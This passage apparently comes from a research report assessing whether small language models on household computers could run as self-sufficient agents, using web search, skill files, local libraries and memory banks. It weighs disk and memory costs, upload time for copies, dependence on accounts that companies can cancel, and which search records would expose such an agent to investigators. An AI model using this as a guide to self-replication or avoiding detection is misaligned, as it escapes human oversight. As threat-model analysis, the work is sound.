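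In the tests by Liu and colleagues, this second model was Qwen3-32B. It condensed the search results into one to three sentences, or reported that they contained nothing useful. The 1.7-billion-parameter agent decided what to ask and combined the replies, while a model 19 times larger did most of the reading. At 4 bits, Qwen3-32B takes at least 16 GB of memory. A household computer with enough memory for Qwen3-32B could run it as the agent, which would make the smaller model unnecessary.

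RE-TRAC-4B relied on GPT-4o-mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers. An agent that depended on it would need an account, which OpenAI could close. Zhu and colleagues do not give a score without this help, so its effect is unknown. When the much larger GLM-4.7 wrote the summaries between rounds instead of the agent, the BrowseComp score rose from 30.0 to 38.5, so the 4-billion-parameter model evidently loses useful information when it writes its own. A 30-billion-parameter version of RE-TRAC, which fits on a good gaming PC, gained nothing from the same change, so it may not have this problem.

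It is less clear whether Nanbeige4.1-3B read web pages itself or relied on another model to summarize them. Yang and colleagues name Jina, a service that extracts the text from web pages, and mention no summarizing model, but the existing agent harness they used for their tests may have included one. If the model read the pages itself, it would need a long context window. Its training included texts of up to 256,000 tokens, and it can make up to 600 tool calls on one problem. The cache for a 256,000-token context could take up more memory than a phone or cheap laptop can spare.

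ORBIT-4B's results show most clearly what a small model can do unaided. In its tests, each search returned the five most relevant Wikipedia passages, and the model read them itself. It scored 53.8 on PopQA (a set of simple questions, many about obscure subjects) and 43.7 on Natural Questions. Its scores on sets of questions that combine facts ranged from 20.1 to 61.1, and it scored 24.2 on FRAMES.

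These scores count only exact matches, so they understate how often the answer was right in substance. But Wikipedia passages are shorter and cleaner than most web pages. Thakur and colleagues say that to catch up with larger agents they would need, among other things, a tool that fetches and summarizes whole pages. A small agent without outside help can look up simple facts reasonably well, but the best scores on long searches come from systems in which a larger model may have done part of the work.

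### More steps, more wrong answers

A model that has learned to search may still accept the wrong evidence. *LiteSearch-VL* (Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra, 2026) studied this with models of 2 and 4 billion parameters that answer questions about images. Such a model might have to identify a building in a photo and then find out who designed it. The models learned by imitating about 36,000 recorded searches by a stronger agent, and GPT-5 judged their answers.

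Before training, the 2-billion-parameter model gave no usable answer to 1,237 of 1,240 questions. Training reduced that number to 514 and raised the model's average accuracy across four sets of questions from 0.1% to 28.4%. The training mainly taught the models how to work as agents, including how to format tool calls correctly and stop with an answer. The 4-billion-parameter model could already finish many of its searches, and its accuracy rose only from 25.6% to 29.0%.

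On the hardest set, the models often ran out of steps before giving an answer. Khaki and colleagues raised the limit from five steps to eight and tested four trained models again on its 500 questions:

| Model | No answer, 5 steps | No answer, 8 steps | Right, 5 steps | Right, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, imitation | 304 | 171 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 billion, imitation and preference training | 297 | 148 | 5 | 9 |
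| 4 billion, imitation | 351 | 236 | 13 | 12 |
| 4 billion, imitation and preference training | 327 | 213 | 12 | 17 |

Across the four models, the extra steps removed 511 non-answers but added only 10 right answers. A few of the new answers were partly right, but most named the wrong person, place or thing.

Khaki and colleagues think this happens because the models find plausible passages but don't compare them carefully with the question. That explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. The researchers did not count how often the right passage was among the search results. The harness also shrank every image to at most 360 pixels on its longer side, so a model could have misidentified the subject at the start and then searched competently for the wrong thing. An agent that works only with text would not have that problem.

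The preference training in the table was meant to correct five mistakes: answering too early, choosing the wrong tool, writing a weak query, repeating a query and ignoring the image. GPT-5 wrote examples of each, and the models learned to prefer a good step to the bad one. This raised average accuracy by 1.0 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger one, both within the margin of error. The five mistakes did not include accepting a passage about the wrong subject, so it remains open whether training aimed at that mistake would work better.

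Liu and colleagues have some evidence that training might help small models resist false reports from searches. They tampered with 10% of the search results. In one version, the tampered searches returned irrelevant text that resembled the right passage, which could lead the summarizing model to report something false. The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 15.3 points, while the trained ones lost only about 4.8, even though their instructions told them to trust search results. However, these were easier questions, and nine results in ten were still sound, so a model could often correct a false report with its next search.

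A wrong answer from a search can harm an agent as much as one it made up. If the agent follows a hosting company's payment rules for a different country, or a page from three years ago, it may pay for a server and then lose it. To avoid this, it has to check that the name, place and date on each page match what it needs to know.

### Which steps training repairs

Training helps most with the first step, noticing the gap, because it teaches the model to search for everything, so the model no longer has to judge what it knows. The model still judges this poorly, as its results get worse when it relies on memory for even a few queries it is confident about.

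Careless training can also teach a model to guess. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that were trained to search by reinforcement learning. A copy of Wikipedia that many researchers use for such training lacked the documents needed to answer 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. One model still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably often from memory, and the training rewarded it for doing so. When they added the missing documents and trained the models again, scores rose by 2 to 6 points, more than the usual difference between training methods.

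For the second step, writing the query, there is little sign of a general improvement. Zhao and colleagues took searches by 8-billion-parameter models trained with four different methods. At each point in a search, they gave the untrained model the same history and asked it to write the next query. They then compared how many of the documents needed for the answer each query found:

| Training method | Untrained model's queries (%) | Trained model's queries (%) |
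|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.7 | 37.2 |
| GiGPO | 40.0 | 49.6 |
| IGPO | 43.6 | 43.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6 | 39.8 |

Only GiGPO clearly improved the queries, and it also led the model to search less often. Search-R1, which rewards only a correct final answer, produced the worst queries of the four but the best average score on the final answers. Its searches repeated one another less, so one query could find what another missed. A small model can therefore make up for mediocre queries by trying different ones, if it has the time and enough room in its context window.

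This persistence also explains much of the progress in the third step, finding the right passage. RE-TRAC-4B and Nanbeige4.1-3B went from finding almost none of BrowseComp's obscure answers to between a fifth and a third of them. The gain depends on training with questions that need long searches. Zhao and colleagues found that, on ordinary questions that combine a few facts, allowing more searches than in training improved scores by at most 0.3 points. Three of their four methods did worse when trained with a limit of 32 searches than with a limit of 4.

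The last step is using the passage, which requires a model to extract the answer and to recognise whether the passage is about the right subject. Trained models of 3 or 4 billion parameters can usually extract an answer from a short passage that states it clearly, and even an untrained model with 1.7 billion parameters did so for three quarters of the questions when the evidence was good. These models are much worse at recognising when a passage describes a similar but different subject, and neither imitation nor extra steps has reliably corrected this.

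## Can written instructions stand in for know-how?

An agent that has found the right fact still has to know how to use it. Developers now write this know-how into skill files, short procedures that an agent reads when it faces a certain kind of task. If these files work for small models, an agent on a household computer could follow procedures it never learned in training.

### What a skill file contains

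A skill is a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts, templates and reference material. Anthropic introduced the format and published it as an open specification, which several agent tools support, according to *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026). SKILL.md starts with the skill's name and a short description of what it does and when to use it, followed by the instructions.

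The harness loads these parts in stages to save space in the context window. At the start of a session, it shows the model only the names and descriptions, which take about 100 tokens per skill according to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026). If the model decides from a description that a skill suits the task, the harness loads that skill's instructions, which should take less than 5,000 tokens. The agent opens the other files only when it needs them. Fifty installed skills therefore take up about 5,000 tokens until the agent opens one.

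Reference documentation and skills have different purposes. The manual for a spreadsheet library, for example, lists every function and its options, while a skill for making pivot tables with that library sets out which functions to use, in what order, and how to check the result. In *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026) relate this difference to psychologists' distinction between declarative memory, which holds facts, and procedural memory, which holds ways of doing things. A good skill often contains facts as well.

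### Gains from curated skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether skills help. Its latest version tests 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks. Each combination attempted every task three times without skills and three times with curated skills, which people had chosen and checked for that kind of task. Scripts checked the results. With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and gains for individual combinations ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

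One task was to use river flow records to find places at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. The skill named the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and the functions for fitting it, and the success rate rose to 68.5%. Another task was to build a pivot table in an Excel file. Agents usually loaded the data correctly but couldn't create the table. A step-by-step procedure raised their success rate from 1.9% to 40.7%.

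The average gain is probably higher than most users would see. Li and colleagues accepted only tasks that were much easier with skills, and they chose unusually good skills, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their quality scale, compared with 6.2 for skills in general. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, point out that a person who picks the right skill has already done the hardest part of the agent's job. They treat results with curated skills as an upper limit and plan to measure how much of the gain remains when agents choose skills from a library, but have not yet published those results.

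Even under these favourable conditions, skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points.

### Small models with skills, large models without

Li and colleagues conclude that small models with skills can match larger ones without them. Their example is MiniMax M2.7, which scored 34.9% with skills, compared with 32.7% for GLM 5.1 and 29.7% for MiniMax M3, both without skills. But they describe the other two models only as "stronger" and give no parameter counts. None of the 18 combinations used a model known to fit on a household computer.

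The AFTER benchmark, presented in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026), did include such models. It consists of 382 workplace tasks in six job roles, with 22 skills. In the main test, each model received a single prompt, with or without a skill, and had one attempt to answer without tools. An answer counted only if it passed every automatic check.

On the tasks of a generative AI engineer, the score of Gemma 4 Effective 4B, which fits on a phone, rose from 15.3% to 29.5% when it was given skills. GPT 5.4's score rose from 40.0% to 43.1%. Belikova and colleagues take this as a sign that skills help weaker models more consistently.

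But that result is not very robust. It comes from the small model's best role, and the main test covered only about 111 tasks, or fewer than 20 per role on average. On a separate set of 185 tasks, the model's score in the same role fell from 8.6% to 8.0% with one version of the skills and to 6.2% with the other. Across all six roles, its best gain was 4.6 points on the main set and 1.4 on the larger one.

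The results for infrastructure engineers, whose work includes deploying software and finding faults in it, are more relevant to an agent that has to keep itself running. They are also more consistent. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved without skills and with skills that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, had written:

| Model | Main set: without | Main set: with | Larger set: without | Larger set: with |
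|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 Effective 4B | 13.8 | 21.2 | 16.8 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 11.3 | 20.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 30.6 | 30.0 | 28.0 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 34.4 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 28.1 | 35.0 | 28.4 | 36.6 |

Nine of the ten comparisons show a gain, but even with skills these models failed more than half of the tasks.

AFTER also allows a fairer comparison of small models with larger ones, because the sizes of its open-weight models are public. The table shows scores across all six roles on the main set, in percent. Each model had two versions of the skills, and the table uses the better score.

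| Smaller model | Without skills | With skills | Larger model, without skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 Effective 4B | 19.4 | 24.0 | Gemma 4 26B: 36.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.7 | 18.7 | Qwen3.5 35B: 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 26.9 | 32.2 | Qwen3.5 122B: 36.5 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 30.9 | 31.3 | GPT-oss 120B: 43.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 36.2 | 39.7 | Qwen3.5 397B: 37.8 |

In the last row, a model that fits on a gaming PC beats one about 15 times larger when it has skills. But it was only 1.6 points behind without them, so most of its success comes from being a good model for its size. In the other four rows, which compare models from the same family, skills closed 3% to 55% of the gap.

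The average gain across the 13 models in AFTER was 2.8 points, far below the 16.6 in SkillsBench. One reason is probably that the models in AFTER had no tools and answered in one go, so they couldn't run a skill's scripts or correct their mistakes. AFTER's skills are also more general, because 22 of them have to cover 382 tasks. When a small agent has tools, a skill can save it a lot of work. In one of Belikova and colleagues' examples, an agent built on Qwen3.5 35B used about 1.5 million tokens to format a presentation without a skill and 336,000 with one. But on another task, the skill raised its token use from 278,000 to 461,000.

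### Short procedures and full documentation

Li and colleagues grouped their tasks by the total length of the skill text that came with them:

| Length of skill text | Gain (points) | Success with skills (%) | Without skills (%) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 19.0 | 56.6 | 37.6 | 22 |
| Second quarter | 21.5 | 41.2 | 19.8 | 22 |
| Next 45% | 14.5 | 53.8 | 39.3 | 38 |
| Longest 5% | 0.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 5 |

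Exhaustive documentation barely helped, but that group has only five tasks. Each length group also contains different tasks, so something other than length may explain the differences. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 to 19 for those with fewer, but these groups also contain different tasks, so the number of skills may not be the cause.

*Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) provides a better comparison because it varied the amount of text while keeping the tasks the same. The tasks were household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters did best with concise skills, and the 27-billion-parameter model with detailed ones. This suggests that smaller models need shorter instructions, but Qwen3 4B did best with a medium length, so training matters as well as size.

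A short skill also has to cover the task. AFTER's handcrafted database skill explains how to do one job, turning an unfamiliar database into a structured text file. The version written by a frontier model has seven sections and begins with a table that matches common questions to techniques. On average across the 13 models, the handcrafted skills added about 0.1 points and the model-written skills added 2.7. The model-written skills probably did better because they applied to more of the tasks.

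### Procedures written by a model

An agent that could write good skills for itself would not need anyone else's. The early version of SkillsBench, from February 2026, suggested that agents could not do this. Models' success rate fell by an average of 1.3 points when they wrote down a procedure before starting a task, whereas curated skills raised it by 16.2 points.

The latest version reports a larger loss. The agent wrote skills in one session without solving the task, then attempted the task with those skills in a new session. Success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. But when Li and colleagues examined individual runs, they found that much of the loss had little to do with the skills' content. In ten of twelve runs with two of the three harnesses, the agent never opened the skill files in the second session. With the third harness, writing the skill could use up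 the run before the agent produced an answer.

Some of the skills were also wrong. In a task to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan, the model confidently stated in its skill that the measurements were in millimetres and converted them, so the answer was off by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill warned against that assumption. Li and colleagues later changed the scoring to accept answers based on millimetres too, so the example mainly shows how a written assumption can go unquestioned.

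In AFTER, model-written skills beat handcrafted ones for 12 of the 13 models. A frontier model drafted those skills, so Gemma 4 Effective 4B was using a far larger model's knowledge. Evidence that a strong model can help others in this way need not contradict SkillsBench, which tested whether a model can help itself.

Agents can benefit from their own experience if they have already succeeded. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) distilled five earlier runs of each task into a skill, then tested the skills on the same tasks. They used two agents, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows success rates in percent on SkillsBench and on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

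| Runs behind the skill | Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | Codex, SkillsBench | Gemini, Terminal-Bench 2 | Gemini, SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 59.4 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 47.6 |
| Five successes | 75.5 | 72.5 | 79.2 | 74.3 |
| Five failures | 51.6 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 41.0 |

Skills based on successful runs helped a lot, but skills based only on failed runs hurt performance. Labelling which runs had succeeded also mattered. With a skill based on three successes and two failures, Gemini scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 when the runs were labelled and 40.0% when they weren't, which is worse than with no skill.

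A benchmark supplies these labels, but an agent working alone often has to judge for itself whether it has succeeded. It can see at once whether a program starts, but it may not learn for weeks whether it filled in a form correctly. A small model also has no successful run to learn from until it has completed the task at least once.

### How skills fail

Jiang and colleagues also compared 528 sets of matched runs to find out what skills change. They used an AI model to judge the skill's main effect in each set. In 65.7% of sets, the skill mainly steadied the procedure by giving the agent an order of steps, a choice of tools or a list of checks. It mainly supplied missing facts in only 4.5%. With skills, failures caused by a badly set-up environment fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, and output in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%.

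These were large models that probably already knew most of the relevant facts. A small model remembers less, so more of the benefit it gets from a skill might come from the facts the skill contains. Facts are also hard to separate from procedure. In the flood task, for example, a skill that names the right statistical distribution provides both a fact and a step.

An agent has to pick out the useful skills from those available. Jiang and colleagues mixed the skills for each task into a pool with unrelated or merely similar ones. As the pool grew from 5 skills to 100, the share of opened skills that belonged to the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. But the success rate did not fall; it was 36.4% with 5 skills and 39.3% with 100. The agents often opened the right skill along with many others, and a related skill can be partly useful.

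A small model on a household computer might not cope as well with so many skill files. Only about one in thirty (3.3%) is the right one. A typical file takes about 1,200 tokens, so thirty would add 36,000 tokens to the context window and its cache.

Even a relevant skill may not suit the circumstances. In 10.0% of the runs with skills, the agent misapplied the instructions or ignored them, for example by following a step whose conditions no longer held. In SkillsBench, some skills led agents to replace a simple method that worked with an elaborate one that they couldn't debug. Belikova and colleagues found a similar problem with a skill for PDF files. They made one version using data scientists' work and another using project managers' work, which raised scores in those roles by 6.2 and 11.7 points respectively. When they swapped the two versions, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points, because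 data scientists mostly extract data from PDFs and project managers mostly summarise them.

Skills did little to make agents verify their work. Agents checked their results only by reading them, without running anything, in 12.5% of runs without skills and 11.7% of runs with them. Wrong algorithms were almost as common with skills (7.4%) as without them (8.3%). A skill can include a check, but its author has to know which one is needed. For a SkillsBench task on measuring vital signs by radar, the curated skill included a second calculation to confirm the first. The model's own version of the skill left out this calculation, and its limits for a plausible result were too loose to catch its mistake.

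### Why the author's knowledge counts as outside help

A written procedure transfers decisions that its author has already made. In the ten tasks with the largest gains, Li and colleagues found skills that contained working scripts with tested settings, the right source of data, or the exact file format required. An agent would struggle to work these out from the task description. The skill's author may have learned them through many failed attempts, which the agent then avoids.

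The model still has to recognise that the procedure applies, fill in the details of the case and adapt when a step fails. A skill for restoring a website from a backup can say which commands to run and which pages to test afterwards. If the backup is damaged in a way the author didn't foresee, the agent has to rely on what it knows about websites and what it can look up. Scripts can leave the model with almost nothing to do, as with EternalSeedBox, but someone has to keep them up to date.

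When a small model succeeds at a task with a curated skill, the result therefore measures the model and the skill's author together. It shows what the model could do with an expert's instructions, which is useful to know if someone might deliberately equip an agent this way, but it doesn't show that the model could have succeeded alone. The same is true if a frontier model helped write the skill, because the file contains that model's knowledge even though it takes no part in the task itself. A skill that an agent distils from its own unaided successes is different, since the agent found that knowledge itself.

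This help is easier to obtain and keep than a person's continuing help. Someone has to write the file only once, and every copy of an agent can carry it. An agent also doesn't need a willing accomplice, because public repositories, marketplaces and partners' collections already contain about two million skills, by Li and colleagues' count. Most of these are for ordinary work such as software development and business administration, and their average quality is well below that of the skills in the benchmark. Skills can also go out of date, and a small model that relies on one because it lacks the underlying knowledge is poorly placed to notice this or correct the skill.

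## Where would the outside knowledge be kept, and what would it cost?

A skill file takes up a few kilobytes, but the manuals and reference works behind it can fill gigabytes. An agent on a household computer could store that material as a library of text, fetch it from the live web, or have it trained into extra weights alongside the model. A library takes up disk space and goes out of date. The web is more current, but companies can refuse to serve the agent. Extra weights are quick to use, but training them on large amounts of knowledge takes far more computing power than a home machine has.

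### Searching a library

To make a library searchable, a program splits the text into chunks of a few hundred words. An embedding model, which is a separate language model, turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. These vectors form the index. When the agent asks a question, the embedding model turns it into a vector too. The search program then finds the chunks with the closest vectors and puts their text into the context window.

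Keyword search needs no vectors. It suits exact names, such as the name of a software option, and some systems combine the two methods.

### How large a library does a small model need?

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of six sizes from scratch, with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each model libraries of different sizes, drawn from the same collection of text, and tested it on nine sets of questions. Each question came with the five best-matching chunks. They summarized the results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from size:

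$$L(N,D,R) = P(N,D) - C\left(\frac{N}{10^9}\right)^{-\delta}\left(\frac{D}{10N}\right)^{-\zeta}\ln\left(1+\eta\,\frac{R}{10^9}\right)$$

*L* is the model's perplexity on the correct answer, which is lower when the model assigns that answer a higher probability. *P* is the perplexity without a library, which depends on the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*. The rest of the formula is the improvement from a library of *R* tokens. The exponent δ sets how this improvement changes with model size, ζ sets how it changes with the amount of training per parameter, and *C* and η are fitted constants.

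On Natural Questions, the set of simple factual questions, δ is 0.60, so a model a tenth of the size gains about four times as much (10^0.60) from the same library, given the same training per parameter. Singh and colleagues tested the formula on combinations of model and training they had not used to fit it, and its predictions were off by 6.3% on average.

With one library token per parameter, the models achieved a median of 91% of the largest gain measured, and libraries up to 20 times that size added little. For a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a phone, that library would contain 4 billion tokens, about the length of English Wikipedia.

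The 91% figure describes a gain in perplexity, not the share of an agent's questions that a library of this size can answer. The libraries were random samples from a web collection of about 4.3 trillion tokens, so a sample of 4 billion has roughly a one in a thousand chance of including any particular page. Most of the pages that could settle an obscure question must have been missing. Singh and colleagues looked at some of the retrieved chunks and found that they often matched the topic without containing the answer. Sometimes a chunk did supply a useful fact, as when a model changed its date for the last visit to the moon from "200 years ago" to 1972.

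Looking up text can help a model even if the model was trained on that text. When the library consisted of pages from the model's own training data, models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters kept 72 to 92% of the gain. They had evidently not retained everything in those pages, which fits the finding that models store little of what appears only a few times in training. A library for a small model could therefore be a copy of ordinary public text, though it would need newer pages to cover anything that had changed since training.

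### Why likelihood and accuracy disagree

The likelihood that models assigned to the correct answer rose most for small models on seven of the nine question sets. But accuracy rose most for larger and more heavily trained models on the six multiple-choice sets where Singh and colleagues could fit the formula to it.

Both can be true. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.1% and a wrong one 2%. A retrieved passage that raises the right option to 1% makes it ten times as likely, but the model still picks the wrong one. If a larger model starts with the right option at 20% and the wrong one at 22%, a small increase in the right option's probability can change its choice. A passage may also make wrong options more likely, since they are usually about the same topic.

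Singh and colleagues traced the reversal to this kind of competition. It appeared as soon as they compared the likelihoods of the options, before the model's final choice. Accuracy is the more relevant measure for an agent, which has to choose one answer and act on it, and by that measure a library does not help small models particularly more than large ones.

These results are a limited guide to agents. The two sets of open factual questions are closest to an agent's lookups, but accuracy on them barely changed, and Singh and colleagues could not fit it. Their models also weren't trained to search or answer from passages, and such training greatly improves how small models use what they find.

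### Disk space for 4 billion tokens

A token of English takes about 4 bytes, so 4 billion tokens take about 16 GB. Splitting them into chunks of 256 tokens, with one vector per chunk, gives 15.6 million vectors. A vector of 1,024 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes 2,048 bytes. Search programs can compress it to 64 bytes by replacing groups of its numbers with short codes.

| Part of the library | Calculation | Size |
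|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 billion tokens × 4 bytes | 16 GB |
| Index, uncompressed | 15.6 million chunks × 2,048 bytes | 32 GB |
| Index, compressed | 15.6 million chunks × 64 bytes | 1 GB |

A search index is usually 1.5 to 7 times the size of the text it covers, according to *LEANN* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Their method shrinks it to under 5% of the text's size by deleting the vectors after building the index and keeping only a map of which chunks of text are similar. A search then recomputes the few vectors it needs. In their tests, searches took under 2 seconds and found 90% of the three closest chunks that an exhaustive search would have found.

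Wang and colleagues warn that compressing vectors makes searches less accurate. The effect on answers may be small, because a slightly different chunk can be just as useful. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) compressed an index from 456 GB to 125 GB, and the average score of a model using it fell from 55.1 to 54.1.

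The CompactDS library is too large for a home computer. It contains 380 billion words from web pages, books, academic papers, forums and other sources. Its index has to fit in memory for fast searches, and even the smaller version needs several times the memory of a good gaming PC. A broad library does improve scores, though. In a simple version of the test, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.3 on exam questions without a library, 49.4 with a copy of Wikipedia and 52.2 with all the sources.

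An agent could carry a much narrower library, because it doesn't need to pass exams in every subject. If each fact took a sentence or two, or about 200 bytes, 100,000 operational facts would fit in 20 MB. Disk space is therefore unlikely to limit it. It would be harder to know in advance which facts the agent will need, and to keep them up to date.

A big library would also slow down replication. Uploading a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter (2 GB) over a 20-megabit-per-second home connection takes about 13 minutes. Uploading the 17 GB library with its compressed index takes almost two hours.

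### Building the index

The agent needs an embedding model both to build the index and to run every search, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Singh and colleagues used one with 8 billion parameters, larger than any of the models they paired it with. *CUBO* (Astrino, 2026) used a smaller one, with 300 million parameters, to search 10 GB of documents on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The median search took 185 milliseconds, and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the answers.

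Astrino reports that the whole system used 14.2 GB, though the parts listed add up to at most 8.5 GB, so the exact requirement is unclear. The first ten search results included between 48% and 97% of the relevant documents, depending on the subject of the test collection.

Building an index can take much longer than searching it. According to *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of offline devices, embedding 950 passages took about 29 minutes on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. At that rate, 15.6 million passages would take 11 months. A gaming PC would be far faster, and copies of an agent could share one index. Suppliers of offline libraries also commonly send the vectors with the text so that users don't have to compute them.

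The device then relies on the vectors to determine which chunks the model sees, so someone who altered them could steer the model towards certain passages without changing the text. An offline library therefore still depends on whoever made it and whoever supplies the updates.

### Memory for reading what was found

Text that the agent has found takes up little space on disk but a lot in memory. The cache that a running model keeps for its context window consists of keys and values, two sets of numbers stored for each token at every layer. In the 3-billion-parameter model that Singh and colleagues trained, which has 26 layers and a width of 2,560, this comes to

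$$26 \times 2{,}560 \times 2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.27 \text{ MB per token}$$

The first 2 is for keys and values, and the second is for the two bytes in each 16-bit number. A token is about 4 bytes of text, so its keys and values take up more than 60,000 times as much space.

Many newer models save memory by letting several parts of a layer share one set of keys and values. The last column shows the result for a model of the same shape in which four parts share each set.

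| Tokens in the context window | No sharing | Four-way sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.1 GB | 0.3 GB |
| 32,768 | 8.7 GB | 2.2 GB |
| 262,144 | 70 GB | 17 GB |

At 4 bits, this model's weights take up 1.5 GB. An iPhone makes 6 GB available to one app, which leaves room for about 17,000 tokens without sharing, or 68,000 with it, if nothing else needs memory. Singh and colleagues supplied five chunks of 900 tokens per question, which would fill about a quarter of the 17,000. Storing the keys and values at lower precision would make room for more tokens.

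Reading the retrieved text also takes time. For the same model, processing it takes about 14 times as much computation as embedding the question. An agent on a slow machine therefore benefits from a search that returns two good passages instead of ten mediocre ones, and from notes that let it discard pages it has finished with.

### Depending on the live web

A live search needs almost no disk space and can find things that no fixed library contains. The two copies of Wikipedia in CompactDS date from 2018 and 2023, which is recent enough for chemistry but not for finding out what a server costs today. The web also has material that collectors of training text tend to miss, especially PDF files such as lecture notes, though some of its pages are out of date.

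For settled knowledge, a good library can work better than web search. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, Google Search raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 48.3 to 51.3, while the full CompactDS system raised it to 55.1. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Google, because the researchers filtered its results more strictly for pages containing the test questions. Without that filter, the model's score with Google on one set of exam questions rose from 42.8 to 46.4, still well below the 53.1 it scored with CompactDS. The two were nearly equal on a set of difficult science questions, and they also did about equally well with a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. None of these tests asked about anything recent, so they did not measure the web's main advantage.

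Access to web search is less reliable than access to a library. Search companies usually require programs to use an account with a key, and they can limit the number of searches, charge for them or cancel the key. A limit that is generous for one agent may be tight for a hundred copies sharing an account, and opening more accounts brings back the problems of payment and identity. Demand can also be high, since a small model trained for long searches may make hundreds of tool calls on one problem.

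An agent may find a page's address but be unable to read the page. Lyu and colleagues found that many of the pages Google returned led to errors, access restrictions or captchas, the tests that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Some companies offer to fetch and clean up pages, but Lyu and colleagues describe these services as heavily rate-limited, paid or both. An agent that used one would also depend on another company.

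Anyone can publish on the web, so an agent may find pages that are wrong or dishonest. Some may contain instructions aimed at AI agents, which a model can mistake for part of its task. A carefully chosen library reduces these risks but does not remove them, since it may contain copies of the same pages. One advantage of the web is that an agent can compare several independent sources, but this only helps if the model can tell which one is right.

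Searches also leave records outside the machine. The search company receives the query, the time, the network address and any account used, and each website the agent opens receives a request for the page. An agent trained to look up everything would therefore leave a fairly detailed record of what it was doing. These records would probably be more useful for investigating an incident than for noticing one, because a single search for server prices looks much like an ordinary customer's. Searching a local library leaves no such records, but an agent that rents servers or receives payments leaves others anyway.

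### Training knowledge into extra weights

A model can also have extra weights that it loads only when their topic comes up. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, built such a system at Apple. They sorted about 4.3 trillion tokens of web text by topic into 16 groups, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this down to a fourth level. Each group has its own block of weights, and the blocks together form a memory bank. When a question arrives, the system finds the matching groups and adds their blocks to the model.

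Training changes a block only when the text belongs to that block's group, so unrelated text can't overwrite the rare facts stored there the way it can in an ordinary model. The system also picks its blocks once per question, so most of the bank can stay on disk, unlike the unused experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

The gains were largest for rare facts. A model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the correct atomic number for only 17% of the chemical elements mentioned least often in the training text. With memory blocks that added about 10% to the weights in use, it got 83% right.

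Pouransari and colleagues also compared the memory banks with a library made from Wikipedia. The table shows average scores on seven sets of questions that require specific knowledge.

| Parameters | No outside knowledge | Wikipedia library (21 GB) | Memory bank | Size of the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 32.8 | 35.0 | 38.4 | 9 GB |
| 410 million | 38.5 | 41.6 | 44.5 | 25 GB |
| 1.4 billion | 46.9 | 49.2 | 52.4 | 42 GB |

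The banks did better at every size, but the comparison favours them. The researchers acknowledge that the models had no training in using passages, and the versions with memory banks had also trained on more text. To check how much the extra training and weights contributed, Pouransari and colleagues gave the models the same block for every question. This accounted for 1.6 of the 5.2 points that the largest model gained in their main test, and the rest came from choosing blocks to suit the question.

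Using the bank adds little time. On a data-centre card, writing 40 tokens took 1,070 milliseconds with the bank and 1,017 without it. Making one takes far more computation. The researchers also added banks to finished open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 3 270M, and trained each on 1.1 trillion tokens. Even for a model that small, the training takes about 10²¹ operations, which would take nine months on a gaming card that sustains 50 trillion operations per second. An agent on a household computer could use a bank that someone else had published, but it could not realistically produce one.

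### How much fits in an adapter

An adapter is a much smaller set of extra weights, trained on top of a finished model whose own weights stay fixed. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much the most common type, LoRA, can hold, using the random-sequence test that Morris and colleagues developed for whole models. The adapters held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter on a very small model, and 2.0 to 2.5 on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training all the weights of the very small model gave 3.95 bits per parameter.

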